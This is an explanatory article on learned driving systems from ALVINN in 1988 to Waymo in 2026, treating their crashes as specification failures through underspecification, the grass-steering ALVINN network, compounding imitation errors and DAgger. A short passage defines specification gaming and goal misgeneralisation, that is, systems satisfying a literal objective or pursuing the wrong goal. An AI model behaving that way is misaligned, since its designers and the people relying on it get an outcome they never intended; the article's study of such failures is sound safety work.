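# Learned driving systems since 1988 as a record of specification failures

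## Learned driving systems and what counts as a specification failure

A learned driving system is software that drives a vehicle, or helps a person drive it, with at least one part trained on examples instead of built from rules an engineer wrote. Researchers have built such systems since 1988, and some are now in everyday use. In September 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave 1,528,823 rides in California with nobody at the wheel, according to the regulator's figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

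Since 1988, learned driving systems have often driven badly even while doing what their training data, objective or rules specified. The specification of a driving system is everything that defines what it should do: the training data, the objective, the object categories, the rules, the stated operating conditions and the tests before release. A specification failure is a failure that would have occurred even if the system had met its specification perfectly. Whether a given crash fits that definition is often arguable, and arguing it requires knowing how the software works.

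### From sensors to steering

Driving software repeats a series of steps many times a second. A perception module turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and categories, such as "cyclist, twelve metres ahead". A prediction module estimates where the moving objects will be a few seconds later. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, calls all of this the dynamic driving task. The term also includes signalling and sounding the horn, but not choosing the destination.

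Engineers can train almost any of these steps. In one common design, a trained network recognises objects and a hand-written planner applies rules about gaps, speed limits and right of way. An end-to-end system is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a steering command or a planned path. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent end-to-end systems learn perception, prediction and planning jointly and expose some intermediate results, such as the tracks of other vehicles. VAD, the model that *CausalVAD* builds on, uses two seconds of history to plan a path for the next three seconds, within an area of 60 by 30 metres.

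A driving system's design affects how engineers find its faults. When a hand-written planner fails to give way, an engineer can look for the rule responsible. An end-to-end system has no such rule, because its instructions are the training examples and the scoring formula.

### Training a policy and testing it

A policy is the learned function from what a system observes to what it does. The simplest way to obtain one is behaviour cloning: record a human driver, then train a network to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad and small when it is good. Given N recorded moments, each with an observation oᵢ and the human's action aᵢ, the training procedure adjusts the policy π to make

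L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

as small as it can. Here ℓ might be the squared difference between the two steering angles. Lanes, pedestrians and crashes appear nowhere in the formula. An error of two degrees costs the same in an empty car park as it does beside a cyclist.

The other main kind of objective is a reward. The system receives points for the results of its actions, and training raises the total it can expect. A designer has to choose the point values, such as one point for each metre of progress and a penalty of a thousand for a collision.

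Under either objective, a policy may come to depend on a shortcut, an unintended cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not a reason for it. Tang and colleagues give the example of recordings in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. A planner trained on them may learn to slow down at intersections, so it brakes at empty ones and reacts sluggishly to a car that brakes anywhere else. The fault stays hidden until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Some shift is hard to avoid because recordings cover some situations far more than others. In nuScenes, a public dataset that researchers often use to score planners, about 75% of the scenes show a car driving straight ahead.

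The kind of test determines how much of this a developer notices. An open-loop test compares a model's predictions with a recording of human driving, so the model's errors never change its next input. The usual scores are the average distance between the planned path and the human's path, and the share of planned paths that would have hit something. In a closed-loop test the model drives, on a road or in simulation, and its errors affect its next input. If a model plans a path half a metre too far to the left, the next image in an open-loop test still comes from the human's correct position, whereas in a closed-loop test it comes from half a metre to the left, a view that the training data may not have contained.

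### Who is driving, and in what conditions

The SAE standard sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the work divides between the human and the system.

| Level | SAE name | The system, while engaged | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
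| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does the whole driving task in its stated conditions | Need not supervise, but takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does the whole task in its stated conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Is a passenger, or is not aboard |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Is a passenger, or is not aboard |

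The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the designers built the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

For most purposes, the main distinction is between driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times, and driverless operation, in which no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving. Driver assistance here means Levels 1 and 2, although the standard uses that term only for Level 1 and calls the two levels together "driver support". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that a person who has to pay attention is still driving, however much the car helps.

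A level describes roles and is a poor measure of safety or skill. A driver who reads a book at Level 2 still has the role of driver. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The manufacturer chooses both the level and the operational design domain, so both are part of the specification, and the manufacturer can get either wrong.

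### What designers want, write down and get

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind distinguished three senses of the word specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, in this case a mug in the right place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping clear of other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

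The ideal for a car is roughly to drive as a careful and competent person would, and nobody has ever written that out in full. The design specification consists of the data, objectives, categories, rules, conditions and tests. A system can follow this specification exactly and still crash if the specification falls short of the ideal. A system whose behaviour falls short of the specification has a different fault, which needs a different remedy.

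Rudner and Toner use the term more narrowly, for the objective alone. They describe learning from demonstrations as a way around specification problems, and count driving among the tasks that suit it. That gives demonstrations too much credit, because a set of recordings is also an instruction to act as these drivers acted, on the roads where they happened to be. In one of the brief's own examples, the training data carried the wrong instruction. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's".

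Specification failures also differ from specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term suggests a system that has found a loophole, whereas many driving failures involve a situation that nobody thought to include in the specification.

*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says that a developer cannot prove that the design matches the ideal, because there is no further standard to judge the specification against. It advises keeping the specification simple: "A 20 page spec won't be correct." A driving dataset is much longer than that. Developers of driverless cars therefore argue for safety from evidence, in a document the industry calls a safety case.

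### Many models fit the same data

A specification can be free of errors and still leave too much open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the model did not train on. In their notation, the expected loss of a model f on the training distribution P is

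R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the input and Y the correct output. F* is the set of models whose expected loss is close to the minimum. A pipeline that responds only to R_P cannot tell the members of F* apart. Which one it returns depends on accidents, such as the random numbers with which training began.

Suppose that in every recording the brake lights of the car in front come on whenever the gap closes quickly. A policy that brakes for the lights and one that brakes for the closing gap would have equal losses on these recordings, but only the second would stop behind a car with broken brake lights.

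D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained each system repeatedly, varying only choices, such as the random seed, that leave the ordinary test score unchanged. They then ran stress tests. Some compared scores across groups within the test data, some changed the conditions (by adding noise to images, for instance), and some altered a single input to see whether the output changed as it should. In all four applications, models with equivalent ordinary scores behaved differently under stress. The study did not test driving, so extending the result to cars is an inference, though a small one for camera-based perception, which relies on the same kind of network.

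The paper distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to rely on the wrong cue. Its example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining that classifier should reproduce the fault every time, whereas in an underspecified pipeline the fault appears with some random seeds and not others. A developer can therefore learn something about the cause of a failure by retraining the model with different seeds.

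### Three invented cases

The test for a specification failure is a question. Would a system that met its specification perfectly still have failed?

If a car's front tyre bursts at speed and the car slides into a barrier before any driver could have held it, the failure is a hardware failure, because the specification assumed a sound tyre and the tyre broke. SAE International likewise lists a sudden blow-out among its examples of system failures. In another case, the car might remain controllable but carry on at full speed because nobody wrote, trained or tested a response to a burst tyre. The burst is still a hardware failure, but driving on is a specification failure, because a system that followed the specification perfectly would have done the same.

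In another car, the planner has a rule to brake for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. When a tram crosses the road, the perception module correctly identifies it, but the car drives into it because the rule doesn't include trams. This is the plainest kind of specification failure, since every component worked as designed and better sensors would not have prevented the crash.

In the last case, a detector misses a wheelchair user on a clear day, although its training images included thousands of wheelchair users, all correctly labelled, and the loss penalised every miss. A detector that met its specification perfectly would have found the wheelchair user, so the shortfall lies in capability or training. This is true even if the release test counts as part of the specification and the detector passed it by finding, say, 98% of all objects. Meeting a specification perfectly means meeting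 every part of it, and the labels covered wheelchairs. The lax test only explains why the company released the detector.

The policy that brakes for brake lights is harder to classify, because another policy with the same score would have stopped. But this policy met its whole specification and still crashed, so the crash counts as a specification failure, though the specification was incomplete rather than mistaken.

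The test works only when applied to the specification as it stood before the crash. If we count "drive safely" as part of the specification, no crash is ever a specification failure, because a system that followed it perfectly would have driven safely. Every crash becomes a specification failure if we treat the crash itself as proof that the specification omitted something.

### The case for capability and engineering

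A rival view holds that most driving failures have little to do with specifications. The designers knew well enough what they wanted and asked for it, but the sensors were too coarse, the network too weak, the code faulty or the computer too slow. This matches how programmers ordinarily think of a bug, which DeepMind (2019) describes as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification.

A subtler view is that learned systems do go wrong in new conditions, but the specification is not at fault. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, each with a hidden performance function that measures what the designers really want. Under its definitions, a problem is one of specification if the agent's reward differs from the hidden function, and one of robustness if the two agree but the agent still does badly. Distribution shift counts as a robustness problem.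 DeepMind (2022) likewise uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even after training with a correct specification.

Some of this dispute is about words. A policy that fails on a kind of road missing from its training data has a robustness problem if "specification" means the reward, and a specification problem if the word includes the data. The rest of the dispute is about remedies, and evidence can bear on it. If capability is the bottleneck, a stronger network or a better sensor should remove most failures without changes to the data, objective, rules or tests. A specification failure should persist despite such improvements until somebody changes what the system has to do, and it might get worse as the model fits its data more closely.

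### Timeline

- **1988:** ALVINN, a three-layer network that Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained on simulated road images, steers a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle along real roads; a version of it later learned to steer by the grass at the roadside.
- **2004:** DAVE, a small radio-controlled truck, learns to avoid obstacles off-road from recordings of a human operator.
- **2016:** DAVE-2, a network from the chipmaker Nvidia, steers a full-sized car on public roads from camera images.
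- **2020:** Waymo opens a driverless ride service to the general public in the Phoenix area of Arizona.
- **Late 2026:** Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas, by the count of Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, with 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, under recall according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and plans for 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports.

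## ALVINN and the grass beside the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is an early case in which we can tell a weak network from a poor specification. Dean Pomerleau built it as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. He found that one of his highway networks steered by the grass at the roadside, measured the harm, then repaired the fault by changing the training examples while keeping the network's design. His thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), describes the fault and the repair.

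### From a camera image to a steering direction

The network in the thesis is very small. Its input is a picture of 30 by 32 pixels, which software makes from a full camera image by averaging a few pixels from each block of 16 by 16. The software also reduces the colours to one brightness value. For a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B, that value is

p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B).

The formula emphasises blue because pavement contains a lot of it, while grass, dirt and yellow paint contain little. Pavement therefore comes out bright and grass dark. The formula also evens out shadows. A final step rescales the picture so that its darkest pixels become −1 and its brightest +1.

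Every pixel feeds four hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Hidden unit j multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

hⱼ = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ).

The hidden units feed 30 output units in the same way. Each output unit stands for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The whole policy has 3,960 weights, not counting any constant terms. The number of hidden units varied over the project. The 1988 version had 29, and Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes one with five.

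Pomerleau did not train the network to switch on one output and leave the rest off. The target was a bell-shaped hill of activity, centred on the direction in which the person was steering. An output unit at distance d from that direction, counted in units, had the target value

t = exp(−d²/10).

If the right direction lay midway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80 and the next pair 0.54. To steer, the software fitted a bell curve to the 30 outputs and took the position of its peak. With this kind of target, a slight shift of the road in the picture calls for only a slight change in the outputs, which makes the task easier to learn. Pomerleau checked the benefit on 66 images. His measure of error, here and in the grass experiment, was the difference in curvature between the network's arc and the person's,

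E = |1/r_network − 1/r_person|,

where r is the radius of the turn in metres. The average error was 0.0030 per metre with the bell-shaped target and 0.0040 with a single active unit as the target.

ALVINN was trained by behaviour cloning while a person drove. Every two and a half seconds, the software recorded an image and the current steering direction. It added 14 copies of the image, shifted and rotated to show the vehicle slightly off course. The new examples replaced old ones in a store of 200, and the software then adjusted the network's weights once. After about a hundred rounds, or four minutes, the network could take over.

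In his first paper on ALVINN, Pomerleau listed as an advantage that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". He also warned that a network trained on live images would drive poorly if those images varied too little. Both remarks proved true of the highway network.

### What the highway network steered by

Each network trained on less than two miles of road. On the highway stretch, the left edge of the picture showed only the grass of the central strip, as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The farther left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle, and the more the vehicle had to turn right. The triangle's size was therefore an unintended cue that predicted the steering direction well throughout the training run, although the reason for steering that way was the position of the lane.

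To see what the network had learned, Pomerleau drew each hidden unit's weights as a grid of squares matching the picture's layout, with white for positive and black for negative. The large weights were in the upper corners, and the centre and bottom of the picture had little influence. The upper right corner mattered for much the same reason as the upper left, since no passing car had appeared there during training.

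A guardrail appears as a bright triangle where the grass had been dark. This does so much damage because a pixel that goes from near −1 to near +1 reverses the sign of its contribution to the sum in hⱼ while keeping its size, and these pixels had large weights. Enough of the lane markings remained in the picture to steer by, but they had too little influence. A concrete barrier on a bridge replaces the grass in the same way.

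Pomerleau called this the transitory feature problem and measured it on 180 highway images, 32 of which showed a guardrail. The network's average steering error on those 32 was more than double its average for the whole set. Because the whole set includes the guardrail images, their average error must have been at least two and a half times that of the other 148. Pomerleau judged that a network controlling the vehicle on that stretch would have steered off the road and crashed.

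### Random noise and artificial guardrails

Adding random noise to the inputs is a common way to stop a network from depending on quirks of its training data. Pomerleau cites an experiment by Sietsma and Dow in which noise cut a network's errors on a signal-classification task from 17% to 0.5%. He trained several networks on the highway images with noise added to every pixel, at standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.2. All of them steered worse than the network trained without noise, especially on the guardrail images. The noise had hidden the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the networks could judge the direction only from the grass.

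Disturbances on a real road come as whole objects. Pomerleau therefore wrote a procedure that painted objects, which he called structured noise, into the training images. It altered an image on three out of every four presentations. Each time, it picked a starting pixel at random, with pixels in the upper corners more likely to be chosen. If the pixel belonged to an existing feature of plausible size, such as the patch of grass, the procedure usually gave the whole feature a new brightness. Otherwise it usually grew a new feature there and filled it with a single random brightness.

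The new feature took its shape from the network's own weights. The procedure chose a hidden unit h and added pixel i to the feature begun at pixel s if

α|wᵢₕ − wₛₕ| + (1 − α)‖i − s‖ < T.

The first term compares the weights of the two pixels, the second is the distance between them in the image, and T is a threshold. Setting α between 0.1 and 0.3 produced compact patches that followed the contours of the weights and so disturbed the hidden unit strongly for their size. One patch looked much like a car passing on the right.

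A network trained on the same image sequence with these alterations did about as well on the guardrail images as on the whole test set. Its weights in the upper corners were small, and its hidden units responded mainly to the line along the left edge of the lane.

The road tests are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence because there were only a handful of runs. The network without noise drove about four miles, on a stretch with no guardrails and very little traffic, before it reached a bridge with concrete barriers and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene. The network with structured noise crossed that bridge and, on its best run, drove 21.2 miles. Fourteen cars passed it on that run without disturbing it. The run ended when the road changed width, which Pomerleau intended to handle by switching to a different network.

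More driving might seem a simpler cure than painting in guardrails. Pomerleau doubted it, because bridges are rare and training lowers the total error. A line of algebra makes his point. Suppose that relying on the grass lowers the error by g on an ordinary image and raises it by c on an image without grass, and that a fraction p of the images have no grass. Relying on the grass then lowers the total whenever

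(1 − p)g > pc.

If relying on the grass does 50 times as much harm on a bridge as it does good elsewhere, it is still a net benefit until about 2% of the images lack grass. Pomerleau considered giving large errors extra weight, but that would also have taught the network to copy the driver's lapses, and taught it nothing about hazards absent from the drive.

### Checking a network before and during a drive

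Weight diagrams explained the role of the grass, but many hidden units have weights with no obvious interpretation. For those, Pomerleau developed a method he called sensitivity analysis. He showed a trained network images in which the road's position and orientation varied step by step, and recorded the activity hⱼ of each hidden unit. Multiplying hⱼ by the unit's weight to the correct output gives its contribution to that output. The sum of the four hidden units' contributions shows whether the network supports the correct steering direction for each road position.

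In one network, two of the four hidden units were almost entirely responsible for activating the correct output, and the other two seemed to do harm. Repeating the calculation for a wrong output 15 places away showed that the second pair helped to suppress it. The method also found faults that were hard to see in the weight diagrams. One network, trained only on straight road and right turns without the shifted copies, strongly suppressed the correct output wherever the road called for a left turn.

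Sensitivity analysis finds faults only in how a network responds to what an engineer chooses to vary, in this case the position and orientation of the road. A network that steers by grass could pass if every test picture had grass in it, because the grass moves with the road. To expose the fault, an engineer would have to replace the grass with something else, and would think to do so only after suspecting that the network relied on it.

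Pomerleau's other tool was a reliability estimate for use during the drive. Four hidden units cannot store an arbitrary picture, so they come to encode the features that were common in training. He added a second set of 960 outputs and trained the network to reproduce its input picture there as well as to steer. A familiar scene should come back nearly intact and an unfamiliar one distorted. If ρ is the correlation between the pixels of the input and those of the reconstruction, then the reconstruction error is

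1 − ρ,

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for a perfect negative.

On a drive that included forks and a change from one lane to two, the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. A check that needed less computation, measuring how far the 30 steering outputs departed from a clean bell curve, did almost as well at 0.90. But it missed a long gap in the right-hand line of an artificial road that Pomerleau showed a network, because the outputs formed as clean a curve as ever. The reconstruction filled in the missing line, so comparing it with the input image showed exactly where the scene was odd.

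Reconstruction error rises with anything new, whether or not it matters for steering. In an earlier form of the method, the error rose on an unusually sharp left turn that the network handled correctly. In a separate paper, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau also limits the technique to "a restricted class" of networks.

A guardrail would probably have raised the reconstruction error, although the forks and the second lane are a different sort of novelty. While the grass was in view, the scene would have looked familiar and the error would have stayed low. The method might have warned a driver at the bridge, but it could not have shown beforehand that the network was steering by the grass.

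### The Humvee at the bridge

*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article by Davide Castelvecchi, opens with Pomerleau recalling a swerve at a bridge. The account broadly matches the thesis but differs in several details.

| Detail | Pomerleau, 1992 | Scientific American, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Before February 1992 | 1991 |
| Vehicle | Navlab II, a "ruggedized" version of the university's test van | A Humvee |
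| Road | A four-lane divided highway | City streets |
| Intervention | By "the safety driver" | Pomerleau grabbed the wheel |
| How he found the cause | Weight diagrams and test images | Tests of the network's responses to visual stimuli |

Both sources support the account that the network relied on grass, that the vehicle swerved at a bridge where there was no grass, and that a person prevented a crash. The year, the Humvee and Pomerleau's hand on the wheel come only from the article, but they are consistent with the thesis. The article's mention of city streets conflicts with the thesis, unless the article was describing the project in general. The thesis is the better source on that point because Pomerleau wrote it soon after the event. It also includes the measurements and the repair, which the article's anecdote leaves out.

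### Was it a specification failure?

The highway network's specification consisted mainly of under two miles of recorded driving, the bell-shaped targets and the formula for scoring errors. A policy could have matched the person's steering at every moment of that drive and still swerved at the bridge, because nothing in the recording distinguished following the grass from following the lane. The swerve therefore meets the test for a specification failure. A policy that followed the lane markings would also have met the specification, so it was incomplete in the same way as the one for the invented car that brakes for brake lights.

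The extra error on guardrail images probably did not come from having only four hidden units. Painting new objects into the same recorded drive removed the error without any change to the network's design. Pomerleau had also tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and up to two hidden layers, and none worked significantly better, but this is weaker evidence because he was comparing general driving performance.

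If the training drive had included a few bridges, a swerve at one of them would instead count as a shortfall in capability or training, because a policy that met the specification perfectly would have steered correctly there. The objective would still be partly at fault, since it gives rare images so little weight.

Structured noise also left the specification incomplete. It trained the network to give less weight to the edges of the image, because Pomerleau assumed that irrelevant objects mostly appear there. He acknowledged that in traffic a car directly ahead will block the middle of the image.

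## Why a copied driver drifts off the road

ALVINN's training drives had another gap because the person at the wheel drove well. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so a recording of good driving contains hardly any pictures of the road from half a metre too far left, and hardly any examples of steering back from there. A network that copies the driver eventually steers slightly wrong. The next picture is then a little unlike those in the recording, so the next steering error tends to be larger, and the car drifts.

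Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that researchers usually treat imitation as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. A driving policy breaks that assumption because its actions determine its next inputs. Software that reads handwriting doesn't have this problem, because misreading one letter does not change the next letter on the page.

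### How the errors add up

Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations a human driver gets into, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability e. Suppose also, pessimistically, that the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so every remaining step has a penalty of 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and a mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is therefore

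Σₜ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2.

If e is only an average over the drive, the mistakes may bunch near the start, where each one spoils the most steps. Allowing for that roughly doubles the bound and gives Ross and Bagnell's result,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + eT²,

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the human driver.

If e = 0.0001 and T = 1000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the simple sum gives about 50 spoiled steps and the exact sum gives 48. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be eT, or 0.1. About nine drives in ten contain no mistake, and in the tenth about half the steps are spoiled on average. Doubling the length of the drive raises the simple sum to about 200, but raises the expected number without compounding to only 0.2.

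Drift only partly meets the test for a specification failure. The first slip is a shortfall in training, because the recording contains the right action for that situation. The errors that follow are a specification failure, because the recording has few examples of a car that is off centre. A perfect copy of the driver would have e = 0 and would not slip, but a gust of wind could still push it to a position the recording doesn't cover. A better network would slip less often, but the recording would still lack examples of those positions.

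### Shifted images and a balanced buffer

Pomerleau saw the problem early. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a simple remedy he considered, in which the driver would swerve on purpose so the network could learn from the corrections. Someone would have had to switch learning off as the car left the lane and back on as it returned, or the network would have learned to swerve. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, including in traffic.

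ALVINN's shifted and rotated images did the same job in software. Each copy moved the apparent position of the vehicle by up to 0.6 metres and turned it by up to 6 degrees. The human had not steered from those positions, so the software had to calculate the right answer. It took the point that the human's steering would reach a distance l ahead and found the arc leading there from the shifted position. If driving straight on would miss the point by a distance d, the radius of the arc is

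r = (l² + d²)/(2d).

Pomerleau set the look-ahead distance l to the distance the vehicle covers in two to three seconds. At 10 metres a second and a look-ahead of 2.5 seconds, a vehicle half a metre off centre on a straight road would be instructed to steer along an arc of radius 625 metres.

The shifted images introduced an unintended cue. Moving the viewpoint to the right leaves a strip of the new image with no data. The first version of the software filled the strip from the nearest known points, which smeared the painted line sideways. The length of the smear predicted the correct steering direction, so the network came to depend on it and drove badly on real images, which have no smear. Pomerleau changed the software to extend lines parallel to the vehicle's heading, and the average steering error on 100 test images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

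Several minutes of straight road could also wipe out what the network had learned about bends, and the buffer of 200 stored images dealt with this problem. One early rule made room for new images by discarding those with the lowest error. This tended to keep images recorded during the driver's lapses of attention, since the network could not learn to match the steering in them. Pomerleau settled on discarding the image whose removal would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead.

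He compared three networks on 100 metres of a paved bicycle path, at 4 miles an hour.

| Training | Mean offset from the road centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side | Not applicable |
| Shifted images | 28.9 cm to the right | 62.7 cm |
| Shifted images and buffer | 2.7 cm to the right | 14.8 cm |

The improvement is large, but the test does not isolate the effect of learning to recover from mistakes. The training stretch ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau blamed that turn for the first network driving off the road. In a separate test, with fewer leaves on the path, a network with both remedies averaged 1.6 cm from the centre with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. A human driver was steadier but slightly further off centre, averaging 4.0 cm with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm.

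### Side cameras and synthetic mistakes

DAVE, the small off-road truck that Yann LeCun, Urs Muller and colleagues built in 2004, learned from two forward-facing cameras and a human operator's steering. According to *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, it got almost 37% of its evaluation examples wrong, yet its developers reported much better performance in practice. This is probably because a driver can begin to swerve round a bush a little earlier or later without harm, even though the difference registers as an error in a frame-by-frame comparison. Even so, Nvidia's engineers later put DAVE's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings.

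For DAVE-2, in 2016, those engineers collected off-centre views by mounting three cameras behind the windscreen. They trained the network on images from all three, although it used only the middle one to drive. An image from the left camera shows roughly what the middle camera would see if the car were too far left, so the engineers paired it with a steering command that would bring the car back in two seconds. They also transformed the images in software to simulate views from other positions, much as Pomerleau had.

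They scored the result with a percentage they called autonomy. For n human interventions in t seconds of driving,

autonomy = (1 − 6n/t) × 100%.

The 6 is the assumed number of seconds a person needs to take over, re-centre the car and hand back control. Nvidia reported about 98% for a typical drive near its New Jersey office, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. Under the formula, 98% means 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes.

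Side cameras were also useful for testing. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a network with very low prediction error could drive catastrophically badly, and that one with fairly high error might drive well. Errors measured on side-camera images tracked driving performance better than errors on the forward camera alone, presumably because those images include situations where the car must recover. Artificial viewpoints also continued to cause problems. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), on the successor to DAVE-2, uses the term "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", which appears to describe the fault Pomerleau had found in the smeared lines.

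More data did not make such tricks unnecessary. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports that plain behaviour cloning was insufficient even with about 30 million examples of human driving. Waymo's planner received a simplified overhead drawing of the road and nearby traffic instead of raw camera images. To create examples of mistakes, its developers took a recorded path, kept its two ends, pushed the middle to one side and fitted a smooth curve through the result. The second half of the curve showed a car returning to its proper course. They gave these examples a tenth of the usual weight so that the planner would not learn to wander, the risk Pomerleau had seen in deliberate swerving. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

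This is fairly strong evidence that drift is not only a matter of capability. Waymo had plenty of data and a perception system to simplify the input, but the planner still needed examples that good drivers seldom produce. The developers said they were testing how far recorded data could go without reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward), which they expected might be needed for merging and similar interactions.

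### DAgger

All these remedies require an engineer to guess which mistakes the policy will make. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that lets the policy make its own mistakes and asks an expert about them.

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
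3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never meet.

The guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

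J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe_N + O(1).

e_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the situations the policies actually visited. O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. When u is small, the cost grows with T instead of T².

The proof treats each round as a test on new situations. Each policy has trained on the situations from all earlier rounds, so over many rounds the policies' average error approaches that of the best single policy. At least one policy must therefore do well in the situations its own driving produces. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and the losses of deep networks do not have that shape.

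Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A human player supplied the right steering, and each round added one lap, or about a thousand examples. With plain copying, more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike. The kart trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

The method is harder to use on a real car, because step 2 puts an unfinished policy in control and the most useful labels come from dangerous situations. The person labelling these situations is not steering, so they must judge the right correction without feeling how the car responds. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that the need for manual labels also limits how far the method scales.

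### When the quadratic penalty goes away

In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues argued that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without querying an expert. They counted mistakes per drive instead of per step.

In the simplest case, the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, and the training procedure chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the driver's own. Consider a policy that departs from the driver's actions at some point on a fraction q of drives. The chance that it nevertheless matches all of n recorded drives is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). Adding up that chance over the whole set shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the recordings has

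q ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

A drive with a departure incurs a total penalty of at most T, so the expected extra penalty is at most T ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the total penalty for a drive has a fixed ceiling, the bound does not depend on the drive's length.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds e fixed while T grows. Longer recorded drives contain more examples, so under Foster's conditions e falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, and eT² grows roughly in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to allow for length. The gap between copy and expert did not grow with task length for the robot, and it shrank slightly in the game.

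One condition is that a single policy must serve for the whole drive. If the right action could depend arbitrarily on the step number, ln|Π| would grow with T and the quadratic penalty could return. The set Π must also contain the driver's policy. This almost certainly was not true in the racing game, because the learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and could hardly have reproduced a human player. It may not be true of driving data either, since people act on things that the sensors do not record, and a large dataset mixes drivers with different habits.

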